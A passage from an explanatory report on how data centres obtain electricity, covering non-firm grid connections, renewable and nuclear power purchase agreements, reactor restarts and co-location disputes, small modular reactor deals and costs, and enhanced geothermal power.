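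The calculation leaves out penalties and the cost of the equipment needed to make the cuts, but the gap is wide enough to cover both for most projects. Data centres that are already connected have nothing to gain from a faster connection, so utilities would have to pay them or change their contracts. The incentive also weakens for a new data centre once the utility has finished the upgrades and can supply it at all times.

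### Connections that data centres don't fully use

Some capacity could become available without data centres switching off any computers. Data centres typically have a load factor (average demand as a share of peak) of 75% to 90%, but their peak may be well below what the connection allows. Spencer and colleagues put average use of nameplate capacity at 75% for hyperscale sites and 57% for shared ones.

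A shared data centre that uses an average of 57% of its 300 MW connection has an average demand of 171 MW. If its load factor is 85%, its peak is 171 ÷ 0.85 = 201 MW, so it never uses the other 99 MW. A hyperscale site with the same connection and load factor would peak at 265 MW and leave 35 MW unused.

The grid operator still has to reserve the full 300 MW, because the owner is entitled to use it at any time. In the earlier example of a substation with 300 MW to spare, the shared data centre would take all the spare capacity. A 90 MW factory next door would have to wait for a third line, although the existing two could supply both customers.

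New sites use the smallest share of their connections because their servers arrive gradually. Operators also request more capacity than they need because they don't know how fast their business will grow and fear that they won't be able to get more later. The exact percentages are uncertain because the load factors come from large data centres in the United Kingdom and the figures for connection use come from a separate dataset. Both averages are also well above the IEA's worldwide estimate for 2025 of just under half of installed capacity.

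Unused capacity can also make a data centre look more flexible than it is. The 500 MW sites in the PJM study never draw more than 435 MW. Koala can always have 326 MW, so it appears to be 174 MW short of its full 500 MW, but the data centre would never use 65 MW of that. A utility that pays customers to stay below their contracted maximum could therefore pay them not to use power they would never have used. Spencer and colleagues suggest "use it or lose it" rules, under which customers would lose reserved capacity they leave idle.

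### Non-firm connections so far

Few grid operators have much experience of connecting data centres on condition that they accept cuts. In 2022 ERCOT introduced an interim process for large customers that wanted to connect within two years, and proposed to study them as flexible loads if they could adjust their demand. By 2023 it had registered more than 750 MW of such load, which Norris and colleagues describe as "data mining" loads. In California, the utility PG&E has a pilot called Flex Connect, which connects large customers sooner if they agree to reduce demand when the local grid is full. According to Kim and colleagues, Great Britain has included non-firm connections in the reforms of its connection queue, after giving some customers connection dates in the late 2030s.

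In Ireland conditions are compulsory, since new data centres can connect only if they bring their own generating capacity.

Utilities, power producers and data centres objected to a 2025 proposal in PJM to connect data centres quickly without guaranteeing them generating capacity, according to Teneo's *How Data Centers are Remaking the U.S Electricity Sector* (2025). FERC rejected most of a later PJM plan for cutting large loads. The federal proposal of October 2025 included a 60-day study for customers that agree to cuts or run their own generators, according to *FERC Order Unlocks New Rules for AI-Driven Demand* by Enchanted Rock, which sells such generators. The federal proposal has not become a national rule.

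In September 2026 Google, Nvidia and others formed the AI Energy Management Alliance to speed up connections for flexible data centres. Another member is Emerald AI, a start-up that develops software for adjusting AI workloads. One of its staff reviewed both the IEA's 2026 report and the PJM study.

The evidence that non-firm connections shorten waits still comes mainly from models. In November, BloombergNEF concluded that such connections can speed up access to the grid, though it found most of the policies it reviewed too new to judge. ERCOT's process is one of the oldest, and the Texas queue has grown enormously since that process began. Flexible customers may still have connected sooner than they otherwise would have, so the queue's growth doesn't show that the process failed. Testing this would require grid operators to publish separate waiting times for firm and non-firm customers.

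## Power purchase contracts for renewables and existing nuclear plants

A data centre operator can fix the price of its electricity years before the site has a grid connection, usually through a power purchase agreement (PPA). Technology companies have long used PPAs to support new wind and solar farms, and since 2024 they have also signed them for power from nuclear plants.

### How a PPA works

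Suppose a technology company agrees to pay a solar farm $50 per megawatt-hour for 15 years. In one common form of PPA, the farm sells its output on the wholesale market and the two sides settle the difference. If the market price is $35, the company pays the farm another $15. If the price rises to $70, the farm pays the company $20. The farm earns $50 either way, and this steady income helps it borrow for construction. The company usually also gets certificates that let it count the output as its own renewable power.

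Under some power purchase agreements, the data centre still buys its electricity from its local supplier like any other customer. Under others, the company buys the plant's electricity, but the grid mixes it with everyone else's before it reaches the data centre.

Signing a PPA for renewables or existing nuclear doesn't add power lines or substations, so it doesn't by itself shorten a data centre's wait for a grid connection. The main exception is a PPA for a new plant where "bring your own generation" rules apply. A new solar farm may also have to wait for its own connection.

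### Wind and solar contracts

Data centre companies signed renewable power purchase agreements (PPAs) for more than 40 TWh in 2025, according to Spencer and colleagues, using S&P Global data. That was about 40% of all corporate renewable PPAs worldwide. If the 40 TWh is a year's output, it equals about 60% of the growth in data centres' electricity use that year.

About 40% of the volume was in the United States. Europe accounted for nearly 15 TWh, ten times as much as in 2021. Between 2021 and 2025, data centres accounted for about 65% of the renewable PPAs signed in the United States and about 20% of those signed outside the United States and Europe.

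Spencer and colleagues project that by 2027 the contracted volume will equal half of the electricity used by commercial data centres, up from less than 20% in 2021. "Commercial" covers hyperscale and shared data centres but not the server rooms that companies run for themselves. A signed power purchase agreement is much stronger evidence than a request in a connection queue, because it commits both sides to a price. But some of the contracts are for plants that don't exist yet and may never be built, for example because a wind farm fails to get its permits.

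Even if developers build every contracted plant, about half of the electricity that data centres use will come from other sources. A company can contract with a solar farm in Texas to cover a data centre in Virginia, although the Texas grid has only weak links to its neighbours. The data centre's electricity comes from plants on the Virginia side, many of which burn gas. Spencer and colleagues distinguish this physical electricity mix from the "financial" mix that companies contract for, and they expect gas and coal to supply about half of the world's data centre electricity in 2030.

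The Texas contract can still cut emissions if the farm wouldn't have been built without it, because less gas then burns in Texas and a tonne of carbon dioxide does the same harm wherever it comes from. If the developer would have built the farm anyway, the contract changes only who gets the credit. Contract totals don't show which of these cases applies.

### Yearly and hourly matching

Most companies that say they run on renewable power use *yearly matching*, which means they buy as much renewable electricity in a year as they use, regardless of when it is produced. *Hourly matching* counts renewable output only up to the amount the data centre uses in the same hour.

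A data centre that draws a constant 100 MW uses 2,400 MWh a day. A solar farm that produces 300 MW for eight hours every day generates the same amount, so the yearly match is 100%. But the data centre can use only 100 MW of the farm's output at a time, or 800 MWh a day, so the hourly match is 33%.

| Contracted supply | Yearly match | Hourly match |
|---|---|---|
| Solar: 300 MW for eight hours a day | 100% | 33% |
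| Solar: 150 MW for eight hours; wind: a steady 50 MW | 100% | 67% |
| The same, with a 400 MWh battery | 100% | 83% |

In this simplified example, which ignores battery losses, doubling the battery to 800 MWh would raise the hourly match to 100%. But real wind can drop for a week, so the last fifth of hourly matching is more expensive than the rest, because it takes far more storage or extra wind farms that sit idle most of the time.

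In 2026, Spencer and colleagues repeated a 2025 finding that wind, solar and batteries can match up to 80% of a data centre's hourly demand at roughly the cost of yearly matching. Getting close to 100% usually costs more but also protects the buyer from high market prices. This protection probably helps explain the 80% result too. A company with only solar contracts has a surplus at midday, when solar power is plentiful and cheap, and has to buy power at night. Batteries move some of that cheap power to hours when it is worth more.

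The finding comes from modelled portfolios rather than signed contracts. The portfolios also leave the other 20% to the grid, which will often mean gas. Still, the finding suggests that a company relying on yearly matching could do considerably better at little extra cost. Google and Microsoft have set targets to match their demand hourly with low-emissions power by 2030. To help meet its target, Google has worked with the utilities NV Energy and Xcel Energy on special tariffs that bring new low-emissions supply onto their grids.

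Ireland requires new data centres to match 80% of their annual demand with additional renewables. This is less strict than requiring them to match it hour by hour.

### Solar, wind and batteries at the site

Building renewables next to the data centre could avoid the distance problem and perhaps the connection queue. The main argument for doing this is speed. In Newkirk and colleagues' study, speed made solar with batteries the cheapest option at most of the American locations.

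BloombergNEF concluded in November 2026 that renewables had played an "extremely limited role" in supplying data centres that couldn't wait for the grid. It said this was because renewables need more land than gas and operators can't increase their output on demand.

Both problems are severe for a large site. A 1 GW data centre with a load factor of 70% uses 6.13 TWh a year. A solar farm in a sunny place averages about a quarter of its maximum output, so the site would need

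6,130 GWh ÷ (8,760 hours × 0.25) = 2.8 GW of solar panels.

At a typical six acres per megawatt, the solar panels would cover about 17,000 acres (68 square kilometres), more than the area of Manhattan. The site would need about 11 GWh of batteries to get through 16 hours without useful sunlight. Five overcast days with half the usual sunshine would leave it another 42 GWh short, more than Google's record-breaking battery in Minnesota will hold.

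The developer could cover those days with gas turbines or engines instead. The solar panels would save a lot of fuel, but fuel is less than half the cost of onsite gas power in the United States, and the developer would still have to buy nearly as many generators as it would without the panels.

BloombergNEF's finding is compatible with Newkirk and colleagues' result, because Newkirk and colleagues assumed that developers could get the land without delay. Most large AI data centres are fairly near cities, where an available block of 17,000 acres is rare. A company willing to build in a remote desert might find that solar works well. Land is also much less of a problem for smaller sites, or where solar provides only part of the supply.

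Renewables are doing better on the grid. Data-centre demand and tax credits are helping to push US additions of solar, wind and storage towards record levels, according to BloombergNEF's *US Clean Power Rises With Data Centers* (2026).

### Existing nuclear plants

A nuclear plant runs day and night except during refuelling and repairs, so a contract with one comes close to hourly matching without batteries. Owners of existing plants signed PPAs with AI-related companies for 7.1 GW between 2024 and March 2026, according to Spencer and colleagues. If that capacity ran 90% of the time, it would produce about 56 TWh a year, more than would come from all the renewable PPAs that data centre companies signed in 2025.

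For most of these contracts, the plant's owner has made a final investment decision, which commits the money. Buyers are usually bound for up to 25 years. The contracts are therefore far firmer than most agreements for new small reactors. But an investment decision is weaker evidence of commitment at a plant that is already running, where there may be little to build, than at one that needs years of repairs.

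#### Restarting closed reactors

American companies are trying to restart three closed nuclear plants, which have a combined capacity of 2.25 GW, using up to $4.4 billion in federal loans, according to the Associated Press' *US is reviving shuttered nuclear plants to meet growing electricity demand* (2026). The plants are Palisades in Michigan, Duane Arnold in Iowa and Three Mile Island Unit 1 in Pennsylvania. All three closed before their licences expired, largely because their power was too expensive. No commercial reactor anywhere is known to have produced electricity again after its owner began decommissioning it.

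Microsoft agreed in 2024 to buy the output of Three Mile Island Unit 1, an 835 MW reactor. Its owner, Constellation, shut it in 2019 and has renamed it the Crane Clean Energy Center. The partial meltdown in 1979 happened in the plant's other reactor, Unit 2.

Grid connection has been one of the main obstacles to restarting the Crane plant, even though it had supplied the grid for decades. In spring 2026, Nuclear News' *Constellation seeks FERC help with Crane restart* (2026) reported that a PJM analysis suggested the plant might not be connected until 2031. PJM had approved a connection from 2027, but the upgrades needed to deliver the plant's full output could take until after 2030, according to World Nuclear News' *NRC and FERC boosts for Crane Clean Energy Center project*.

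Constellation's solution was to move connection rights from another plant. On 1 June FERC let it transfer 760 MW of rights from two units at Eddystone, near Philadelphia. Those units had been due to close in 2025, but the government ordered them to stay open to keep the grid reliable. They can still generate, but they can no longer earn money from PJM's capacity auctions.

In July, federal regulators said the Crane restart was on track for mid-2027, according to The Express' *Concern persists as former Three Mile Island nuclear plant progresses* (2026). World Nuclear News' *NRC completes environmental review of Crane restart* (2026) reported that by late September the Nuclear Regulatory Commission had finished its environmental review and found no significant impact. Constellation said the work was ahead of schedule. It had also asked the commission for an exemption and three licence changes,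 which would let the reactor run until April 2034, and it plans to seek an extension to 2054.

The 2027 date is plausible, since the owner and the regulator both support it, but problems could still arise in the last steps. Palisades is the furthest along of the three, and its owner, Holtec, began loading fuel in August 2026. Holtec then paused because a fuel assembly had tilted, the Associated Press reported. Edwin Lyman of the Union of Concerned Scientists, a group that has long criticised nuclear safety standards, argued that the owners weren't spending enough to make the old plants safe. Todd Allen, a nuclear engineer at the University of Michigan, said the work was complicated but relatively straightforward, and cheaper than building a large new reactor.

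### New supply and redirected supply

Restarting a closed reactor adds electricity to the grid, and so does an *uprate*, in which the owner fits better turbines, steam generators and controls to get more power from a running reactor. A contract for a plant's existing output adds no electricity unless the plant would otherwise have closed.

Suppose a grid gets 2,000 MW from reactors and the rest from gas. A company opens a 1,000 MW data centre and signs a PPA for half of the reactors' output. The reactors produce exactly what they did before, so gas plants must supply another 1,000 MW. Under the contract, the data centre's electricity counts as nuclear, and the other customers now get a larger share of theirs from gas.

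Several recent deals combine new and existing supply. In October 2026 Google signed a 20-year PPA with Constellation to support 890 MW of uprates at 11 reactors, and a 15-year contract for 2,700 MW from the company's existing plants, according to World Nuclear News' *Google and Oracle deals support long-term US plant operations* (2026). Days earlier, Amazon had signed a PPA that supports a 190 MW expansion of the Calvert Cliffs plant in Maryland. The expansions under the two 20-year PPAs total almost 1.1 GW, according to Walton's *Constellation, Google strike 890-MW nuclear deal in PJM* (2026).

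| Plant | Buyer | New supply | Existing supply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three Mile Island Unit 1 (restart) | Microsoft | 835 MW | – |
| Duane Arnold (restart) | Google | over 600 MW | – |
| Constellation plants in PJM | Google | 890 MW | 2,700 MW |
| Calvert Cliffs | Amazon | 190 MW | Not given |
| Vogtle and Hatch, Georgia | Google | 96 MW | – |
| Susquehanna, Pennsylvania | Amazon | – | up to 1,920 MW |

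The contracts in the table would add about 2.6 GW and redirect at least 4.6 GW. The table leaves out other deals, including Meta's contracts with Constellation and Vistra, so the proportions are only a rough guide.

Plant owners reply that contracts for existing output keep reactors open. Constellation says the 2,700 MW contract gives its plants a secure income. The argument is partly convincing, because low power prices closed all three of the plants that companies now want to restart. In Finland, a Google contract for up to half of the Loviisa plant supports upgrades and an extension of its life to 2050. But the argument is weaker in PJM today, where payments to power plants have hit the regulatory cap. Federal tax credits also protect American reactors when prices fall. Talen, which owns most of the Susquehanna plant, said its contract with Amazon would reduce its reliance on these credits,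 so the plant was probably not about to close.

In *Why we're backing America's existing nuclear plants*, Google's energy chief, Corio (2026), wrote that other customers would bear none of the cost of the uprates. That may be true of the construction work, but it doesn't cover the effect of Google's demand on prices. If new data centres used all 3,590 MW in the two Constellation contracts, demand would grow four times as much as supply. The timing could also be a problem, because a data centre takes one or two years to build, while Constellation expects to finish the first uprate by 2028 and Google expects the last before the end of 2032.

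### Co-location and who pays for the grid

Some developers want to build data centres beside existing power plants and take electricity directly from them, before it reaches the grid. This arrangement, called *co-location*, can save years because the data centre may not need new long-distance lines. It can also raise other customers' bills in two ways.

First, the grid loses the plant's output. If 1 GW of a reactor's power goes straight to a data centre, the region has to replace it, which is expensive when supply is tight. An ordinary PPA for existing power has much the same effect once the new data centre starts up.

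The second concerns who pays for the grid. A co-located data centre may avoid grid charges on the grounds that its power never crosses the grid. But if it relies on the grid whenever the reactor stops, someone has to pay for the lines and backup plants it needs.

Suppose a network costs $1 billion a year and serves customers with a combined peak of 10,000 MW, so they pay $100,000 per megawatt. A 500 MW data centre opens beside a reactor, and backing up its supply adds $20 million a year to the network's costs. If the data centre pays nothing, everyone else's charge rises to $102,000 per megawatt. If it pays the same rate as other customers, the charge falls to about $97,000, because the cost is spread over 10,500 MW. The dispute is therefore about who pays, and a large new customer can lower other customers' bills if it is required to contribute.

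Oracle plans to take some of the output of the Point Beach nuclear plant in Wisconsin and says it will cover about $300 million in rising energy costs that other customers would otherwise pay. State regulators still have to approve the plan, according to World Nuclear News.

#### The Susquehanna case

The best-known American dispute over co-location began at Susquehanna, a 2.5 GW nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. In 2024 Talen sold Amazon a data centre campus there with room for 960 MW and a direct connection to the reactors. An existing agreement allowed 300 MW of direct supply. PJM, Talen and the local utility, PPL, proposed raising that limit, but FERC rejected the proposal in November, according to World Nuclear News' *New supply agreement expands Talen-Amazon partnership*. FERC found that PJM hadn't justified departing from its standard terms, but it did not ban co-location.

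In June 2025, Talen and Amazon announced a revised contract under which Talen will supply up to 1,920 MW, about three-quarters of the plant's capacity, to Amazon data centres across Pennsylvania. The reactors feed the PJM grid, Talen sells the power to Amazon as a retail supplier, and PPL delivers it, according to Power Magazine. The contract runs to 2042 at full volume, with options to extend, according to the American Nuclear Society's *Talen and Amazon expand their partnership for Pennsylvania*. The companies planned to move the original 300 MW to grid delivery in spring 2026, while the plant was shut for refuelling.

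Talen Energy's *Talen Signs 750 MW Long-Term Capacity Agreement* (November 2026) reports that the Amazon contract and a new deal for one of Talen's other plants brought the contracted share of the company's gross margin to 40% through 2036.

With grid delivery, Amazon uses PPL's lines as an ordinary customer does, which largely resolves the objection about network charges. The objection about supply remains because the contract adds no generating capacity to match the new data centres.

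FERC has since moved from individual agreements to general rules. In December 2025 it ordered PJM to write clear terms for co-located customers, including new services for those that need only limited power from the grid. In June 2026 it found gaps in PJM's rules, including on co-location. Until FERC rules on PJM's reply, a developer planning a co-located data centre can't be sure what it will pay to use the grid.

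## Agreements for small modular reactors and next-generation geothermal plants

Spencer and colleagues count 45 GW of agreements between data-centre operators and developers of small modular reactors (SMRs), compared with 7.1 GW of contracts for existing nuclear plants. The SMRs have not been built, and by December 2026 none was supplying a data centre. If all 45 GW ran 90% of the time, the reactors would generate about 355 TWh a year, almost three-quarters of what the world's data centres used in 2025.

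### What small reactors gain and lose

A small modular reactor (SMR) usually has a capacity of up to 300 MW, while a conventional reactor has 1,000 MW or more. Both split uranium atoms to produce heat, which makes steam to drive a turbine. "Modular" means that the maker builds large sections in a factory and assembles them on site. Companies use the term SMR loosely, and the IEA counts TerraPower's 345 MW Natrium reactor as one.

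Small modular reactor designs differ greatly. GE Vernova Hitachi's BWRX-300 produces 300 MW and boils ordinary water, which circulates without pumps. X-energy's Xe-100 produces 80 MW and uses gas as its coolant. Its fuel is coated particles packed into balls, which operators can replace without stopping the reactor. The coating holds in radioactive material even at very high temperatures. X-energy therefore expects to need an emergency planning zone of only 400 metres, compared with 16 km for a conventional American reactor, according to World Nuclear News' *US issues landmark construction permit for Texas SMR plant* (2026). The smaller zone would make it much easier to build the reactor near a customer.

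Factory production should save money because workers repeat the same tasks and learn to do them faster. Shorter construction also reduces the interest a developer pays before the plant earns anything. But a small reactor loses economies of scale, since it still needs its own control systems, safety case and guards. A common engineering rule of thumb is that the cost of a plant rises with its size to the power of 0.6. For a 300 MW reactor and a 1,200 MW one, that gives

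cost of small reactor ÷ cost of large reactor = (300 ÷ 1,200)^0.6 = 0.44.

The small reactor produces a quarter of the power for 44% of the cost, so each kilowatt costs about 1.7 times as much.

Small reactors have to make up the cost difference by being built repeatedly. If the cost fell by 10% each time the number of reactors doubled, the small design would match the large one at about the 38th reactor, or at the sixth if the cost fell by 20%. Nobody knows which rate is realistic, and in France and the United States conventional reactors often became more expensive as companies built more of them. Either way, an SMR maker needs a long series of orders for one design, which is why agreements with data-centre operators could matter so much.

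### How 25 GW became 45 GW

The IEA gives three different dates for the growth in these agreements. In their executive summary, Spencer and colleagues write that the total rose from about 25 GW at the end of 2024 to 45 GW at the end of 2025. In a later chapter, they write that companies announced the extra 20 GW in January 2026. The IEA's press release, *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025, even with tightening bottlenecks*, gives 45 GW as the total "today", meaning April 2026.

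The January date is probably a mistake, because the deals listed in the same chapter run from January 2025 to January 2026. The date slightly affects the total because Meta announced its agreements with Oklo and TerraPower, for about 4 GW, in January 2026. If the 45 GW includes them, the total at the end of 2025 was about 41 GW.

About half of the first 25 GW came from a single non-binding agreement, listed in the IEA's *Multiple signs point towards a new era for nuclear power*, for the Californian start-up Oklo to supply up to 12 GW to Switch, which runs shared data centres. More than half of the next 20 GW came from Deep Fission, which wants to put small reactors in boreholes about a mile deep. Its agreements for 12.5 GW are also non-binding, according to the Abu Dhabi oil company ADNOC, and cover other large customers as well as data centres.

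AlgeriaTech's *From Boardroom Interest to Signed Contracts* gives a total of 6.6 GW for Meta's deals, including 2.6 GW from up to eight TerraPower reactors, but the parts it lists add up to only 6.4 GW. Eight reactors of 345 MW each would produce about 2.8 GW, which would bring the total to 6.6 GW.

| Developer | Buyer | Capacity | Form of agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep Fission | Data centres and other large customers | 12.5 GW | Non-binding |
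| Oklo | Switch | up to 12 GW | Non-binding |
| X-energy | Amazon | about 5 GW | Purchase deal and a stake in the developer |
| TerraPower | Meta | up to 2.8 GW | Agreement for up to eight reactors |
| Oklo | Meta | up to 1.2 GW | Development agreement |
| Oklo | Equinix | up to 0.5 GW | Pre-agreement |
| Kairos Power | Google | about 0.5 GW | Order for six or seven reactors |
| Stellaria | Equinix | 0.5 GW | Pre-order |

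These deals come to 35 GW, or 78% of the IEA's total. Oklo and Deep Fission account for 26.2 GW, or 58% of the total. These shares are approximate because the IEA hasn't published the capacity it assigned to each deal. Without the two largest agreements, the pipeline would shrink from 45 GW to about 20 GW. Oklo has yet to open its first power plant, and at 75 MW per reactor, it would have to build 160 reactors for Switch alone.

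The total also excludes the many announcements that don't specify a capacity, including several of the European ones on the IEA's list. Adding them would make the total larger but no more certain.

### Firm and conditional agreements

A firm PPA commits the buyer to pay for a plant's electricity. Under a conditional offtake agreement, the buyer may have to pay only if the developer gets a licence, raises the money and finishes the plant by a certain date at an acceptable price. Some agreements don't oblige the buyer to do anything.

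Spencer and colleagues call the SMR agreements "less formal" and say the technology is too immature for firm financing. Lenders want a proven design and a guaranteed buyer, but the buyer wants to know the price. The developer can't be sure of the price until it has built a reactor, and it needs financing to build one. Kauf's June 2026 slides for the IEA show firm power purchase agreements separately from conditional agreements.

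The public power agency Energy Northwest plans to build a plant called Cascade in Washington State. According to Voltgrid News' *Energy Northwest Cascade SMR* (2026), Amazon has the right to buy power from the first 320 MW, and the developers could expand the plant to 960 MW. Amazon can decline the power if it is too expensive, but it also anchored a $500 million investment round in X-energy, which shows more commitment than a letter of intent. At the cost per kilowatt now expected for Canada's first SMRs, 5 GW of SMRs would cost more than $60 billion, so the whole investment round would pay for less than 1% of it.

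Smaller developers have weaker agreements. NANO Nuclear, which is developing a very small reactor, has only non-binding agreements with data centres, according to Voltgrid News' *NANO Nuclear KRONOS* (2026), which draws on the company's annual filing.

AlgeriaTech wrote that by April 2026 the largest technology companies had turned their interest in nuclear power into "legally binding offtake agreements". That description fits Meta's contract for power from Vistra's existing plants much better than it fits Meta's agreements for new reactors. Even a binding contract can be conditional. For example, it may require the buyer to pay for a plant's power without requiring anyone to build the plant.

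The main American precedent is a 462 MW plant that NuScale, an SMR developer, planned in Idaho for a group of small utilities, mostly in Utah, which could withdraw if the price rose too far. In January 2023 the target price rose from $58 to $89 per megawatt-hour, even after federal subsidies, and the estimated cost reached $9.3 billion. The partners cancelled the project that November because too few utilities had signed up. Technology companies are richer than these utilities and care less about the price of power, but they could also lose interest if AI spending fell. Spencer and colleagues warn that such a pullback would seriously set back SMRs, and say public money will be needed to reduce the risk.

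### Progress towards a 2030 start

In the IEA report, Spencer and colleagues expect the first commercial SMRs to start operating around 2030. That date makes sense only for the kind of projects that Western data-centre operators are backing, because two small reactor plants already run commercially, one in Russia and one in China. The Russian plant, which is floating, has run since 2020 and took about 13 years to build. The Chinese plant opened in December 2023 after 11 years of construction, and its gas-cooled reactors use the same kind of fuel balls as the Xe-100. Udinmwen (2026) confirmed in November, in *US regulators authorize four modular reactors at an industrial site*, that no SMR was operating commercially in the United States.

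American regulators have recently met or beaten their review schedules. In September the Nuclear Regulatory Commission approved what NRC (2026) calls the nation's first small modular reactor, at Clinch River in Tennessee. The 14-month review finished four months early, according to World Nuclear News' *First construction permit issued for BWRX-300 SMR in the US* (2026). In November the commission issued a permit for four Xe-100 reactors at Long Mott, beside a Dow chemical plant in Texas, within its 18-month schedule.

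| Project | Reactors | Status in late 2026 | Expected start | Main customer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Darlington, Ontario | Four BWRX-300s | First one under construction | End of 2030 for the first | Ontario's grid |
| Kemmerer, Wyoming | One Natrium | Site work under way; lead contractor left | 2031 | Regional grid |
| Clinch River, Tennessee | One BWRX-300 | Construction permit; no construction date | Early 2030s at best | Regional grid |
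| Long Mott, Texas | Four Xe-100s | Construction permit; no decision to build | Early 2030s | Dow's chemical plant |
| Cascade, Washington | Four to twelve Xe-100s | No permit application | 2030s | Amazon has a right to buy |

Of the five, only Cascade has a data-centre company as its main prospective customer, and it is the least advanced. If its developers applied for a permit in January 2027 and the review took 18 months, they could start building in mid-2028. They would finish in 2032 if construction took four years, which would be quick for a new design.

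Both projects have permission to build, but their developers haven't yet decided to go ahead. The Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), the government-owned utility behind Clinch River, is still negotiating with partners over how to share the cost. Its interim chief executive, Mike Skaggs, said local people shouldn't have to pay for first-of-a-kind technology that benefits the whole country. Dow expects to consider only a preliminary investment decision in 2027. Both projects will also need operating licences before they can run.

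Opponents of the Long Mott permit criticised the two-stage process for "pushing consideration of critical safety questions to a later date", Udinmwen reported. Regulators can approve construction before the developer has finished the design, and settle the remaining questions in the operating licence. This lets construction start sooner, but a problem found late could mean changing a half-built plant.

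TerraPower is well ahead of other developers, but its project in Kemmerer has run into trouble. Its lead contractor, Bechtel, left in September after the companies failed to agree on terms for the next phase. Bechtel's layoff notice covered about 200 employees (Thibault, 2026, *Bechtel splits with Bill Gates-backed nuclear project, files layoff notice*). TerraPower will invite new bids for the main construction contract (World Nuclear News, 2026, *Bechtel steps away from TerraPower project*). The company says site work will continue and the plant will still open in 2031 (Bleizeffer, 2026, *Lead contractor pulls out of Gates’ Natrium nuclear power plant project*).

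By mid-October TerraPower hadn't named a replacement. Meadows (2026), in *Kemmerer Plans For 1,600 Nuclear Plant Workers In Limbo*, reported that plans to house up to 1,600 construction workers were on hold because Bechtel had been choosing the housing companies. A delay in Wyoming would also affect Meta, whose eight reactors would use the same design.

Kairos could supply a data-centre company sooner. In August 2025, TVA agreed to buy up to 50 MW for Google's data centres from a Kairos reactor in Tennessee, which is planned to start in 2030. This is one of the few contracts by a utility to buy power from a new kind of reactor. If the reactor opens on time, the IEA's date will be right, but 50 MW is only about a thousandth of the 45 GW.

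NANO Nuclear's first reactor will be a research reactor at the University of Illinois. The company plans to apply for an operating licence in 2028 and load fuel in 2029 or 2030, according to Voltgrid News. Even if it keeps to this schedule, it will have little operating experience to offer data centres by 2030.

#### Fuel

Some SMRs also need fuel that is hard to get. Conventional reactors and the BWRX-300 use uranium enriched to less than 5% uranium-235, the isotope that splits easily. The Xe-100, Natrium and Oklo's reactors need uranium enriched to up to 20%. Until 2022 the only commercial supplier of this more enriched fuel was in Russia. After Russia invaded Ukraine, TerraPower postponed the 2028 opening of its Wyoming plant by at least two years because it had no other source.

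The American company Centrus has since started production in Ohio, but by mid-2025 it had made only 900 kilograms, while a single large reactor needs tonnes. Data-centre operators can avoid this risk by choosing a reactor that runs on ordinary fuel. The BWRX-300 does, which is one reason it looks closer to commercial use than most of its competitors.

### What the first reactors will cost

The best published cost estimate for small modular reactors comes from the Darlington project in Ontario, because its owner has started building. In May 2025 the province approved a budget of C$20.9 billion (about US$15 billion) for four reactors with a combined capacity of 1,200 MW. That works out to US$12,500 per kilowatt, five times the cost per kilowatt that the IEA assumes for a small gas turbine.

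Using the capital recovery formula from the onsite gas calculation, with a 7% return over 60 years, R is 0.0712. A reactor that runs 90% of the time produces 7.88 MWh a year per kilowatt, so its capital cost comes to

$12,500 × 0.0712 ÷ 7.88 = $113 per megawatt-hour.

Fuel, staff and maintenance come on top of that. An onsite gas plant with a 25-year life costs about $84 per megawatt-hour in total at the IEA's US gas price. In Europe, with gas at $15 per million British thermal units, it costs about $178, so an SMR at Darlington's price might be competitive there.

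Ontario's budget also includes the savings that SMR makers promise. The first reactor is budgeted at C$6.1 billion, plus C$1.6 billion for works that all four will share. The other three are budgeted at an average of C$4.4 billion each, 28% less than the first. These estimates were made before the first reactor was finished, and the first reactors of a new design usually cost more than planned. The IEA warned in early 2025 that the nuclear industry had to deal with costs, project overruns and financing.

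### Whether data centres are the right first customers

Supporters argue that large technology companies can get SMRs past the expensive early units. Jason Cooper, who runs GE Vernova Hitachi's nuclear business, said at the time of the Clinch River permit that building a fleet was "essential to scaling nuclear energy" in the United States, because each project could reuse the licensing work, suppliers and lessons of the last. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) similarly said in *Data centres, artificial intelligence and cryptocurrencies eye advanced nuclear* that demand from technology companies could open a new route to commercial SMRs in markets that don't have them yet.

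Paying $50 more per megawatt-hour for electricity would cost a 1 GW data centre about $310 million a year, less than 1% of the $40 billion to $50 billion it costs to build and equip. A technology company could justify that premium, which would be hard to justify for a utility serving households.

The orders are spread over many designs. The IEA's list of deals from 2025 and early 2026 includes more than a dozen developers, and an order for one does not help the others learn to build their designs more cheaply. Meta's eight reactors would share one design and total about 2.8 GW, which might be enough to bring down that design's cost.

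The IAEA's director general, Rafael Grossi, also thinks location is an advantage. Grossi told UN News (2026) that SMRs have a small footprint and can go on data-centre campuses, while traditional plants need huge investment and take around ten years to build. With reactors on site, technology companies wouldn't have to worry about limits on the regional grid.

That works only if the site has enough spare reactors. A 1 GW data centre could run on 13 Xe-100s, but some would be out of service at any given time. If each reactor is available 95% of the time, by the same binomial calculation as for gas turbines, the site would need 17 to limit shortfalls to about 10 hours a year. The four spare reactors would equal the whole Long Mott plant. Because reactors are so expensive, a grid connection would usually be a much cheaper backup.

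Sceptics object mainly to the timing. Castilho (2026), in *Trying to Get Away From Gas Turbines, Data Centers Place Their Hopes*, reported in August that some experts doubted SMRs could break through at all, and wondered whether the technology was mostly benefiting from a public-relations push. ADNOC is also doubtful, noting that firm nuclear agreements cover only extending or restarting existing plants, and that new designs are expensive and take years to develop. ADNOC sells oil and gas, so it has an interest in this conclusion, but the permits and contracts of 2026 mostly support it.

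Data centres are much faster to build than reactors, so a data centre that starts construction in 2027 will need another source of power for several years. Many will use onsite gas. Blue Energy, a developer in Texas, plans to combine a gas plant with a BWRX-300 reactor, and submitted the first part of its permit application in September.

The IEA's 2025 analysis, summarised in its *Energy supply for AI*, projects that SMRs will start supplying data centres only after 2030. If the investment doesn't materialise, nuclear power's share of data centres' electricity could fall to about 10% by 2035, according to NucNet's *US and China to lead growth in nuclear power* (2025). The agreements are therefore best seen as bets on supply in the 2030s, and most of them cost the buyer little.

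### Next-generation geothermal power

Geothermal plants generate electricity from underground heat. A conventional plant needs hot rock that already contains water and enough natural cracks for the water to flow, which few places have. Hot rock without water or cracks is much more common, and *enhanced geothermal systems* are designed to use it.

The developer drills a well several kilometres down into hot rock, then turns the drill sideways, as shale gas companies do. The developer then drills a second well nearby and pumps in water at high pressure to open small cracks between the two. Once the plant is running, cold water goes down one well, heats up as it passes through the cracks and comes up the other. At the surface, it heats a second liquid with a lower boiling point. The vapour from that liquid drives a turbine, and the water goes back underground. The plant can run day and night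 and needs no fuel.

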